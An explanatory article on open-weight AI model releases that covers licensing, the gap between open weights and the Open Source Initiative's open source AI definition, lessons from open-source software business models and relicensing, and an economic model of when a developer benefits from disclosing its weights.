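# Open-weight AI models: public benefits, licenses and the business case for free release

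## What an open-weight release is and what its advocates claim

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Meta, Nvidia, several large Chinese developers and at times OpenAI have published the weights of models that cost them a great deal to train. Some releases have carried commercial conditions since at least 2023, and in 2026 several developers attached them to their largest open-weight models.

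Advocates of open-weight release say it benefits the public, gives something back for training on public data, still lets the developer earn money from services, and strengthens competition. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, and sometimes counts against them.

### What is in the download

A model's weights are numbers, which are close to random when training starts. The developer feeds the network text, split into tokens (short words or pieces of words), has it guess each next token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later guesses. Training stops after trillions of tokens, and what the model can do then depends on those numbers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion of them. They take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).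 Together with the inference code, which is the program that runs the model, the weights make a working system.

A downloader can run the model on their own machines without sending prompts to another company, and the developer cannot change or withdraw that copy. Someone without the machines can pay another company to run it for them, which is called hosted inference. A researcher can inspect the network while it works, whereas a closed model's customer sees only the output. A company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own data, without needing the original training data. If the license permits, anyone can also share the original or altered version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can remove a model's safeguards by the same means, and that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

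The download usually lacks the training code, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), according to a comparison by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. The OECD treats openness as a spectrum because a developer can open or restrict code, data and weights separately. The missing materials matter most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorize and forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

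### Why open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024, after two years of work. The definition requires four freedoms taken from software: people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. A harder requirement is the precondition that people have the "preferred form to make modifications", which for ordinary software means the source code. For a machine-learning system, it means the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

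For data information, the developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to find it.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI does not require developers to release their training data, though descriptions of it often suggest otherwise. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, names the training data as a key element. Critics objected to this gap on the day the definition was published (BigDATAwire, *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data*, 2024). The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, and that users can combine a description of unshareable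 data with unshareable data of their own.

DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in April 2026, does not meet even the looser rule. Its weights and the code in its public repositories carry the MIT License, one of the most permissive software licenses, and the August 2026 version kept that license. But the model card (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the data for the main phase of training only as "public data", meaning freely accessible information from the internet, and "licensed data", which the company obtained from third parties under contract. The card names no dataset or supplier, so a skilled person could not use it to build an equivalent system.

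The MIT License cannot fix this, because a license only covers what people may do with what they have received and does not oblige the developer to release anything else. DeepSeek's omission is typical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the definition requires. The omission may hardly matter to a company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records, but it matters much more to an auditor, or to a writer who wants to know whether the model was trained on their books.

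### A short chronology

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice of releasing weights to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current era of AI in 2012. That date is doubtful, because even AlexNet's original code came out only in March 2025, after the Computer History Museum had negotiated with Google for five years (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). A better-documented early case is *DeCAF* (2013), which trained a network of AlexNet's design and promised to release the parameters so that others need not retrain it. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing worries such as spam and offensive output. It published the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers under a noncommercial license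 on February 24, 2023, and a week later the weights leaked through the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model at Christmas 2024 and of a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. By late that month Nvidia had briefly lost over half a trillion dollars in market value. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and Meta followed with Muse Spark Open on October 15.

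### Who pays for what

Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in a bedroom at his parents' house, on one computer with two Nvidia cards. Leading models now cost far more, so giving them away is puzzling. RedMonk reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Training is a one-time cost, while running the model costs something for every token. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough numbers for a rough comparison. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and running the model takes about two. So:

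- Training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations
- Running: 2 × 49 billion ≈ 10¹¹ operations per token

By this estimate, the main training run took as much arithmetic as processing about 100 trillion tokens for users. The estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic for long texts, as well as the later stages of training and any failed experiments, which the developer also pays for.

If a developer spends F on development, c on serving each token, and sells Q tokens, it needs an average price of c + F/Q to break even on token sales alone. Once it publishes the weights, a rival host can download them and break even by covering only its own serving cost. The rival also benefits from the developer's engineering. For example, DeepSeek designed V4 so that, with a context of a million tokens, generating each new token takes 27% of the arithmetic its predecessor needed, and anyone who hosts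 V4 can have that saving. The developer may have lower running costs or a better-known name, but only the developer has to recover F.

Such rivals appear quickly. Eleven days after DeepSeek released the weights of its August model, NVIDIA (2026) was offering the model on a trial service, with a notice that NVIDIA had neither built it nor owned it. Seven platforms, including Groq and Together AI, sold access to Muse Spark Open from the first day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

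The claim that anyone can run an open-weight model needs some qualification. A mixture-of-experts model computes with only a small part of its network at a time, but the whole network normally has to sit in fast memory. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, fits on two top-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Kimi K3's file would not fit on that pair. Most people will use the largest models through a hosting company, and openness will let them choose which one.

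### The four claims

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the claimed public benefits into four groups. First, outsiders can check what a model does without relying on the developer's word. Second, academics and safety organizations can do research that a paid interface would not allow. Third, more people can adopt the model and build on it. Fourth, the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI spreads beyond a few powerful countries and companies. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued early for the research benefit, on behalf of scientists without access to large amounts of computing infrastructure.

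Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argues for open models by citing people who, he writes, could not have done their work with rented ones. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released everything, including the data and training code.

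These are good examples of what people gain by owning a model, but they are weaker evidence for releasing the weights of a frontier model. The cassava model is small enough to run on a phone, and the Swiss release included much more than weights. According to the framework, the benefits depend on how much the developer shares. A fair test would measure the benefit a release adds beyond cheap access to a closed model, then subtract the marginal risk, which is the harm the release makes possible beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow.

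The second claim is about fairness. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, Duane O'Brien, the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, traces every AI system in the headlines, including closed ones, to researchers who shared their work openly and to the free software that came out of it. The argument is stronger when it is extended to training data. Meta trained the first LLaMA on Wikipedia, code from GitHub, books from Project Gutenberg and a large crawl of the web. Millions of people made that material, mostly without any thought of AI, and a company that keeps the resulting model closed is charging them for access to something they helped to make. Paying each of them is hardly practical, because nobody can say how much one forum post contributed to a model. Giving the model to everyone at least gives them something in return, including those whom no royalty scheme would find.

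The argument is most open to attack when it moves from research to data. Unlike O'Brien's researchers, who chose to share their work, many people whose writing ended up in a web crawl made no such choice. The benefit also goes to whoever has the hardware to run the model, which may be a cloud company that contributed nothing. And when a developer doesn't publish a list of its data, contributors cannot find out that it owes them something. Still, contributors get more from a model they can download than from one they can only rent, and that may be enough to support the claim. Fees complicate the claim further. Meta released Muse Spark Open with what it calls "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, but not all, pay nothing.

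Advocates answer Garman on the third claim, that the developer can earn from services, by arguing that a free model spreads faster than a paid one and that each new user might buy something else. RedMonk's examples are companies with another product to sell. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google have cloud businesses. Even a lab with little besides its model can sell hosted inference, and it knows that model better than anyone. Rival hosts don't always undercut the developer. When Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

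That was the first day, however, and list prices are not evidence of profit. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and considers the finances of labs like DeepSeek and Moonshot especially uncertain. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), drawing on Mozilla's data, provides stronger evidence against the business case: open models account for 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue. Low prices are good for users, but someone has to pay to train the next model. The revenue figure excludes what Nvidia makes on chips, so it counts mainly against the version of the claim in which the model itself is the business.

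The fourth claim is that open weights could increase competition among both hosts and developers. A customer who dislikes one host can move to another without changing models, while a closed model ties its users to one provider's infrastructure and fees, as the Open Source Initiative points out. Closed developers must justify their prices against a model that anyone may offer at little more than the cost of running it. A startup can also build on released weights without first raising the money to train its own model. On this view, a release can hold prices down even if few people use it, because customers could switch to it.

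Openness does not guarantee that use will be spread across many models, though. About 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. The third and fourth claims are also in tension. If hosts compete until the price of a token is close to the cost of producing it, customers benefit but the developer recovers none of F from its own token sales. A developer can protect that income by requiring large hosts to negotiate before they sell the model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, but this restricts some of the competition the release was supposed to create.

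## What free and open-source software shows about giving a product away

Software companies faced the problem of earning money from a free product decades before AI labs did. A large program, like a model, costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. Once a company releases its source code (the text that programmers write and read) under an open source license, rivals may sell the program too. Some companies that released their code this way failed, and others grew large. Several of the large ones later decided their licenses were too generous.

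### How companies earned money from free code

Red Hat built its business by selling support for Linux, a free operating system. Investors valued the company at $17 billion in December 1999, according to *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000). Eric Allman wrote the free Sendmail program at Berkeley, and by 1998 it handled an estimated 80% of all email traffic. The company he founded, Sendmail, Inc., set out to sell add-ons such as friendlier interfaces, while two of its engineers worked almost full time on the free version.

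Other companies sell hosting. Redis makes a free database that keeps data in memory so that programs can fetch it quickly, and runs it for paying customers as Redis Cloud. MongoDB, another database company, relied partly on dual licensing. Its free license, the AGPL, required any company that modified the database and ran it as a public service to publish its own source code. A company that didn't want to do so could buy a commercial license instead, as MongoDB (2018) explained in a press release.

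VA Linux sold computers tuned for Linux. They were a complement to the free software, meaning a product that people buy together with it, so every new Linux user was a possible customer. In December 1999 the company was worth $10 billion. In June 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky listed "The Company Formerly Known as VA Linux" among open source's casualties in *Strategy Letter V*, published on Joel on Software.

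The free product mostly serves people who never pay. In 2018 MongoDB counted over 40 million downloads and more than 7,400 customers, or roughly 5,400 downloads for each customer. Many of those downloads must have been repeats or idle experiments, so the paying share of real users was higher than one in 5,400. MongoDB could afford the nonpaying users because a copy running on someone else's machine cost it almost nothing. The same is true when people run an open-weight model themselves, but with a free chatbot, every token costs the developer something.

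### Why people and firms contribute

Lerner and Tirole asked why thousands of skilled programmers would work for free on products that often benefit Fortune 500 companies. They found altruism an unsatisfying answer because nobody had explained why programmers should be more altruistic than people in other industries. They treat contributing as an ordinary career decision. A programmer takes part if the immediate and delayed net benefits add up to more than zero. The immediate net benefit is any wage, plus the value of fixing a problem the programmer personally has, minus the value of the time spent. The delayed benefit is reputation, which brings the respect of peers and perhaps a job offer or venture capital.

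Lerner and Tirole call the prospect of that later reward the signaling incentive. It is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort affects the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open code makes the work more visible because an outsider can read a contribution, see who wrote it, and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever, whereas a buyer of commercial software sees only the finished program. The theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect manuals and easy interfaces, because these impress few programmers, who admire work on operating systems and programming languages. Sendmail, Inc. was selling to users who needed this neglected work.

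The evidence comes from case studies of Sendmail, the Apache web server and the programming language Perl. Apache's founders were mostly system administrators struggling with the same faulty server software, and several contributors later got jobs at companies such as IBM. This fits the theory well, but three successful projects can't show how often contributors benefit.

Lerner and Tirole set two conditions for a company to profit from releasing code. The release must raise its profit on a complementary product, and that gain must exceed the profit the code would have earned if kept closed. The second condition is easiest to meet for a company that is too small to compete with the code or too far behind the leader to lose much. AI looks similar so far, as RedMonk notes that the best-performing American models are all closed. Leaders may have other reasons for staying closed, though, such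 as worries about misuse.

Even a company that meets both conditions will tend to contribute less than would be best for everyone, because its rivals share the benefit. The Linux Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 500 IT leaders and reports that active contributors get back two to five times what they put in. The foundation exists to promote open source, and companies that contribute heavily may differ from the rest in other ways.

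Netscape's case is the closest of these to a model release. In 1998 it published part of the code of its web browser, which it had already built in-house. Outside developers then made about two dozen postings. Lerner and Tirole conjecture that the release came too late, after Netscape had done most of the exciting work, and that outsiders did not trust a company to keep the code public and give them credit. A trained model is even more finished when it is released.

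### Making the neighboring product cheap

Spolsky's 2002 essay gives the best-known explanation of why companies fund free software. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go, and Miami's hotels can charge more. A company therefore gains when its product's complements, the things people buy along with it, sell at the lowest sustainable price, which happens when many competitors offer much the same thing. Spolsky writes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." IBM was turning into a consulting company, so it funded free business software that clients would need help with. Transmeta, which made processors, hired Linus Torvalds to keep working on Linux, which he had created.

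Spolsky's essay discusses the weak spots in its argument more openly than many later retellings do. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software, but the servers did poorly and the business was dropped after AOL bought the company. Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, supported free software and also developed Java, a language whose programs run on any maker's machine, which made Sun's own hardware easier to replace. A cheap complement raises demand for a whole category of product, and the company that paid for it benefits only if customers then buy its version of that product. It is also easy to find a strategy behind a free release after the fact. Spolsky suspected that Netscape's managers had no such plan and simply went along with their developers.

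The argument also complicates the claim that free release strengthens competition. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same pattern, describes companies that try to dominate one layer of a technology while encouraging fierce competition in adjacent layers. On this account, a company can use a free release to increase competition in one market because it hopes to reduce competition in another. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, warns that investing in open models could likewise lead to more concentrated markets.

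### What free code is worth to its users

In January 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published a working paper that estimated the dollar value of open source software. According to the technology site The Stack, they combined a census of the free code inside companies' software with scans of nearly nine million websites. They counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard formula, COCOMO II, to estimate the hours of labor needed to write it from scratch.

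"The Value of Open Source Software" estimates that paying programmers to rewrite all the widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, which is the supply-side value. The demand-side value is $8.8 trillion, the cost if every company had to rewrite every package it uses. The paper concludes that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist.

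The demand-side figure is about 2,100 times the supply-side one because so many companies use the same code. The developers could not have collected the difference as revenue, since most users would have looked for something cheaper if each package had been priced near the cost of rewriting it.

Whitacre (2024) points out in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* that if free software vanished, someone would write each package once and sell it, so thousands of companies would not each write the same library. The working paper tries this assumption in an appendix and gets $177 million, about 50,000 times less than its headline figure. Whitacre concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra. That seems too low, since $177 million is less than a twentieth of the working paper's own estimate of what it would cost to write the code once. The working paper also leaves out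 operating systems, so none of these totals includes Linux.

Whether to choose $8.8 trillion or $177 million depends almost entirely on what users would do without the free product, and the same question arises for models. Multiplying the cost of training Kimi K3 by the number of companies that use it would give an enormous but meaningless sum, because hardly any of them would have trained their own model. Most would have rented a closed one, so the release should be compared with renting.

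### Cloud hosts and the license changes

Free code also benefited cloud companies. In 2015 Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch, a search engine developed by Elastic, which the software's permissive Apache license allowed without payment. MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz complained in 2018 that cloud vendors could "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community". According to Redis (2024), most of the company's commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers. These software companies were in the same position as an AI developer whose rivals host its open-weight model.

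Four companies responded by replacing their licenses. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) gives the details for the first three:

| Company | Date of change | Old license | New license |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | AGPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL) |
| Elastic | January 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License |
| HashiCorp | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | Business Source License |
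| Redis | March 2024 | BSD | SSPL or Redis Source Available License |

The SSPL, which MongoDB wrote, lets anyone host the software, but a company that does so must publish the code of the entire service, including its tools for management, monitoring, backup and storage. Few cloud companies would accept that, so a host is likely to ask for a commercial license instead, as Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024) explains. The Redis license forbids selling the database as a managed service outright. The Open Source Initiative never approved the SSPL, and people usually call software under such terms "source available".

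Elastic's *Amazon*, a blog post from January 2021, blamed the change on the company's largest rival. The post accused Amazon of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark, letting customers think that the two companies ran the service together, and imitating Elastic's paid features. But Hall (2021) argued that the change may have had less to do with Amazon's conduct than Elastic said, and called it a typical move for a company built on open source.

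A new license does not change the terms of versions already released. Redis confirmed that anyone could keep using its older versions under the old terms indefinitely. A cloud company could therefore take the last free version and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, forked Elasticsearch from version 7.10. HashiCorp's license change led to OpenTofu, a fork of its tool for setting up cloud servers, and *Open Source Licensing 2026* (Kim, 2026) calls the split a schism. AWS, Google and Oracle backed the Redis fork, Valkey, which had over 700 contributors by May 2025, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*.

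Elastic and Redis then partly reversed themselves by adding the AGPL as a license option, Elastic in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Both insisted that the restrictive licenses had worked. Elastic wrote that Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and that the confusion among customers had mostly cleared. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), said the company had achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but admitted that the earlier license change had hurt relations with the Redis community.

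This is a modest success. The cloud companies still have a free database to sell, though they now have to pay their own engineers to develop it. Neither Elastic nor Redis went back to the permissive license it had started with. The AGPL counts as open source, but it requires a company that modifies the code and hosts it to offer the modified source code to its users.

The financial results are no clearer. RedMonk looked at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, along with Confluent, which had changed its license before going public. Revenue grew at about the same rate after the changes as before. MongoDB's market value rose sharply, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time. This doesn't show that relicensing was useless, because the sample is small and growth might have slowed under the old licenses. But it gives a model developer little reason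 to expect that a stricter license will fix its finances.

### How far the comparison carries over to models

Model weights can be copied just as code can, and they give customers much of the same control. A lab can't take back a model that someone has downloaded, just as Redis couldn't take back its old versions. NTIA adds that a startup with its own copy needn't fear losing access if it comes to compete with the large developer that made the model.

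Fear of lock-in also applies to AI models. Open weights let a company change hosts, but that doesn't make it easier to switch models. Spolsky was reluctant to switch to a free browser because it handled one keyboard shortcut differently, and a company that has written and tested hundreds of prompts around how one model behaves may be just as reluctant to switch to a better one.

The comparison is weaker on who pays for development. Linux began as a few tens of thousands of lines of code, and other people gradually added to it. About 5% of developers account for 93% of the supply-side value of free software in the Hoffmann study, according to heise online's *Harvard study*, but those developers could work in small steps, and others could continue where they stopped. A large model needs one organization to pay for a training run before anyone can use the result. NTIA puts the cost of training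 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around $100 million. MongoDB spent about three times that on research and development, but over a decade.

Forking is therefore a weaker threat to an AI lab than it was to Redis. If a lab closes its next model, everyone keeps the last open one, but patching it is not enough to produce a competitive successor, and somebody has to pay for a lot more training. Users therefore depend more on the developer's goodwill, and a host that dislikes a new model's terms has fewer ways to avoid them.

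Outsiders also do little to improve the original weights. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) cites earlier studies finding that released models stay mostly static while their communities move on to newer ones. Lerner and Tirole's theory suggests two reasons. First, successful open projects split the work into modules that people can handle separately, but a fine-tune can change weights throughout a network, and no maintainer can review those changes line by line. Second, someone who wants a reputation does better to publish a derivative model under their own name, and some derivatives become more popular than the model they came from.

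Much of the collaboration happens in the software that runs models. Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program that began in March 2023 as a way to run Meta's LLaMA on an ordinary computer's processor. Over three years it accepted 7,681 contributions and came to support 17 kinds of hardware. Individuals made about 65% of the accepted contributions in the early quarters but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team made a larger share. Employees of eight hardware makers have contributed, as Spolsky would expect, since free models that run well on a company's chips help it sell those chips. When this work makes models cheaper to run, it benefits both the developers of those models and all their rivals.

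Weights are also much harder to read than source code. They resemble what Lerner and Tirole call object code, the strings of zeros and ones that most commercial software companies ship and that programmers can hardly interpret or modify. The resemblance is only partial, because people can fine-tune a model to change its behavior without understanding its numbers. Still, nobody can look through the weights and admire a clever solution, which removes one of the main rewards for contributing to free software. The licenses that MongoDB and Redis used to put pressure on hosts rest on copyright in the code, but RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all.

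Running costs may matter most to the business case. A company that didn't want to pay Elastic or Amazon could install Elasticsearch on its own servers. Most users of the largest open-weight models need another company to host the models for them, and Elastic and Redis struggled to compete with much larger cloud companies at hosting.

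## Economic models of a developer's decision to open its weights

Lerner and Tirole's test for releasing code is that the gain on a complementary product must exceed the profit given up. The same test applies to model weights. Economists have since formally modeled the decision for AI, but they disagree about what a developer gains from openness, and therefore about when it should release its weights and whether a government should push it to do so.

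### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A cloud company has trained a model and keeps it closed. It has 1,000 business customers. It earns a yearly profit of $50,000 per customer from model fees and $20,000 per customer from other computing they rent, for a total of $70 million a year.

If the company publishes the weights, its model fees fall to zero, but 6,000 businesses adopt the model, six times as many as if it kept the weights closed. Each business rents computing that earns the cloud company supplying it $20,000 in profit. If a share s of them rent from the developer, the developer earns 6,000 × $20,000 × s, or $120 million × s. Release pays if that exceeds $70 million, so s must be above 58%.

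Now suppose a rival cloud company publishes a free model of similar quality, and everyone who uses it rents the rival's computing. If the first company stays closed, it keeps 500 customers but has to cut its fees until it makes $20,000 from each on the model, plus $20,000 on computing, for a total of $20 million. If it releases its model and half of the 6,000 businesses choose it, the company makes $60 million × s. Releasing is now more profitable than staying closed if s is above 33%.

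The result is different if the rival sells no computing. Its free model runs on anyone's servers, so a share s of the 5,500 businesses that use it will rent computing from the first company even if that company keeps its own model closed. Staying closed earns $20 million + $110 million × s, while releasing earns $120 million × s. Release never pays, because the rival's free model already gives the company nearly all the benefit that its own release would. A rival's release can therefore reduce what a developer gains by following, as well as what it gives up.

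Some evidence supports the first effect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for model access, reports that closed competitors cut prices measurably after each major open release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds that companies are less likely to release a model the further it is ahead of its rivals, and that large technology companies are more likely to release theirs. Both findings fit the example, since a leader has more fees to lose and a large company usually has more complements to sell. But large companies can also better afford a release that loses money, so the second finding doesn't prove that they release models to sell complements.

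The share s is harder to estimate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that only a small subset of AI buyers can turn published weights into a working service, which requires accelerators, specialist staff and tools for evaluation and monitoring. The rest need a host, but they may not choose the developer.

### How openness can help a later rival

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues study a developer that keeps charging for access while it decides how much to disclose. The more it discloses, the more it risks helping a later competitor.

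The economic model has two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and a single deployer builds an application on it. In the second, an entrant offers the deployer another AI model.

The incumbent starts by choosing a license fee, w₁, which the deployer pays for each unit of use, and a degree of openness, η₁, between zero and some maximum. Openness covers whatever makes the model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and the right to modify it. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues set things up so that effort, the quality of the application and the amount people use it are all equal, and one number, Q₁, stands for all three. The deployer earns r per unit of use, and c measures how costly adaptation is. Its first-period profit is

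(r − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

and the effort that maximizes this profit is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(r − w₁) / 2c

The deployer therefore does more when the fee is lower or the model is more open.

In the second period the deployer can stay or switch. The cost of reaching quality Q₂ is:

- if it stays: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- if it switches: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂′)]

Here η₂ and η₂′ are the second-period openness of the incumbent and the entrant. The number k measures how much the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model, for example where it fails and how best to adapt it. The model itself does not improve.

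The term 1 + η₁ in the cost of switching represents a risk to the incumbent, because the tools and technical details it published in the first period also make the entrant's model easier to adopt. For example, DeepSeek built one of its smaller models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the same fine-tuning software supports both, so a company set up to adapt Qwen could reuse part of its setup for DeepSeek's model.

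The game ends after the second period, so neither developer has any reason to hold back then. Both open fully, and the incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee. The deployer then stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

which means that its private experience must be worth at least as much to it as the incumbent's earlier disclosures. Openness raises both sides, because it increases use and therefore learning, but within the range Xu and colleagues study it raises the right side faster. For each fee there is thus a limit on openness, beyond which the deployer leaves:

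η₁ = k(r − w₁) / [2c − k(r − w₁)]

A lower fee raises the limit, because cheaper access leads to more use and more learning.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The incumbent can charge either a high fee or a low one, and only three strategies are worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and loses the deployer. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which lets it open the model further than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

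One set of illustrative values in the paper is r = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. With these, the formulas give:

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's choice in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.192 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Defend | 2.5 | Rises from 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.237 to 0.267 | Dominate | 0.5 | Rises from 1.14 toward 1.5 | Stays |

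When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by disclosing very little, which would reduce first-period use too much. Harvest earns it 7.8, all in the first period. At k = 0.192, Defend earns the same total, 4.1 in the first period and 3.7 in the second. Openness drops sharply at this point because the incumbent starts disclosing less to keep the deployer as a customer in the second period.

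As learning gets stronger, the deployer has more reason to stay, so the incumbent can disclose more without losing it. At k = 0.237, cutting the fee by four-fifths also becomes worthwhile. The incumbent earns 2.4 in the first period under Dominate, compared with 4.4 under Defend, but 6.0 in the second, compared with 4.0.

A developer may therefore release a very open model either because it has given up on keeping its customers or because it is so sure of keeping them that it is willing to disclose a lot. The fee would help distinguish the two cases. The pattern also depends on the values chosen, since one or more of the three ranges can be empty with other values, and nobody has measured k for a real deployer.

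### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness, a Harvest developer changes nothing. A Defend developer has to disclose more while charging the same fee, and total welfare (the profits of both developers and the deployer, plus the benefit to users) rises. Under Dominate, however, the incumbent was charging a low fee so that the deployer would learn its model and stay. Full disclosure makes the deployer certain to leave, so the incumbent does better to charge the high fee while it can.

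At k = 0.26, for instance, the incumbent would choose an openness of 1.41 without the rule. The rule raises openness to 1.5, but the fee also rises, from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while use in the second rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare falls by about 3%.

Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. With these values, it occurs only when k lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range they study. At k = 0.25, the same rule raises welfare. The trap also affects only developers that would voluntarily have chosen more than nine-tenths of the maximum openness.

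The trap can disappear when experience carries over between models. In an extension of the economic model, the deployer's work with the incumbent's model also makes it better at adapting the entrant's, by a factor of 1 + k̂Q₁. This makes the deployer harder to keep, so the incumbent has less reason to choose Dominate, and a deployer that switches keeps some of its skill. With the same values, there is no trap once k̂ exceeds about 0.005, roughly 2% of the k at which the trap occurs. A team that has learned to build tests, clean data and handle user complaints would probably carry over more than that.

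The trap also requires disclosures to help with the entrant's model at least two-thirds as much as they help with the incumbent's. In an example where the high fee is slightly lower and k = 0.26, adding a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use, against revenue of 5, turns the loss from the rule into a gain.

If the entrant must pay to enter the market, the incumbent gets a fourth strategy, Exclude. It limits disclosure just enough to make entry unprofitable, then charges the high fee in the second period too. With the original values, a full-openness rule raises welfare in this case, even after subtracting the cost of entry. The trap remains possible when entry is very cheap.

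For these reasons, the trap is a weak argument against openness rules in general, though it does show that a regulator should watch prices after imposing such a rule. Existing laws also require much less than the rule in the model. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require specific disclosures, some of which go only to authorities or customers.

### Subsidies and mergers

A subsidy for the deployer can backfire for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues consider a payment of 0.5 per unit of use, with the low fee now set at 0.8. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. The model becomes fully open, and the two developers, the deployer and users all gain, though the government's spending could outweigh those gains.

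When k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Dominate to Defend instead. The subsidy increases current use, which makes the high fee more profitable, so the incumbent raises its fee to 2.5 and discloses less. The deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it, and welfare falls even before counting what the government spent. Outside these two narrow ranges, the strategy does not change and the subsidy only increases use.

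A merger of the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee between them. The merged firm opens its model fully, since its own deployer cannot leave, and puts more effort into adaptation from the start. But it no longer uses the entrant's model, even when that would be cheaper to adapt. With the original values, merging raises the two companies' joint profit when k is above about 0.124, but users gain only when k is above about 0.172. Between those points, the companies would want a merger that leaves users worse off. Letting the merged firm use the entrant's model for part of its work reduces any loss to users from the merger.

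### Does the deployer have to pay?

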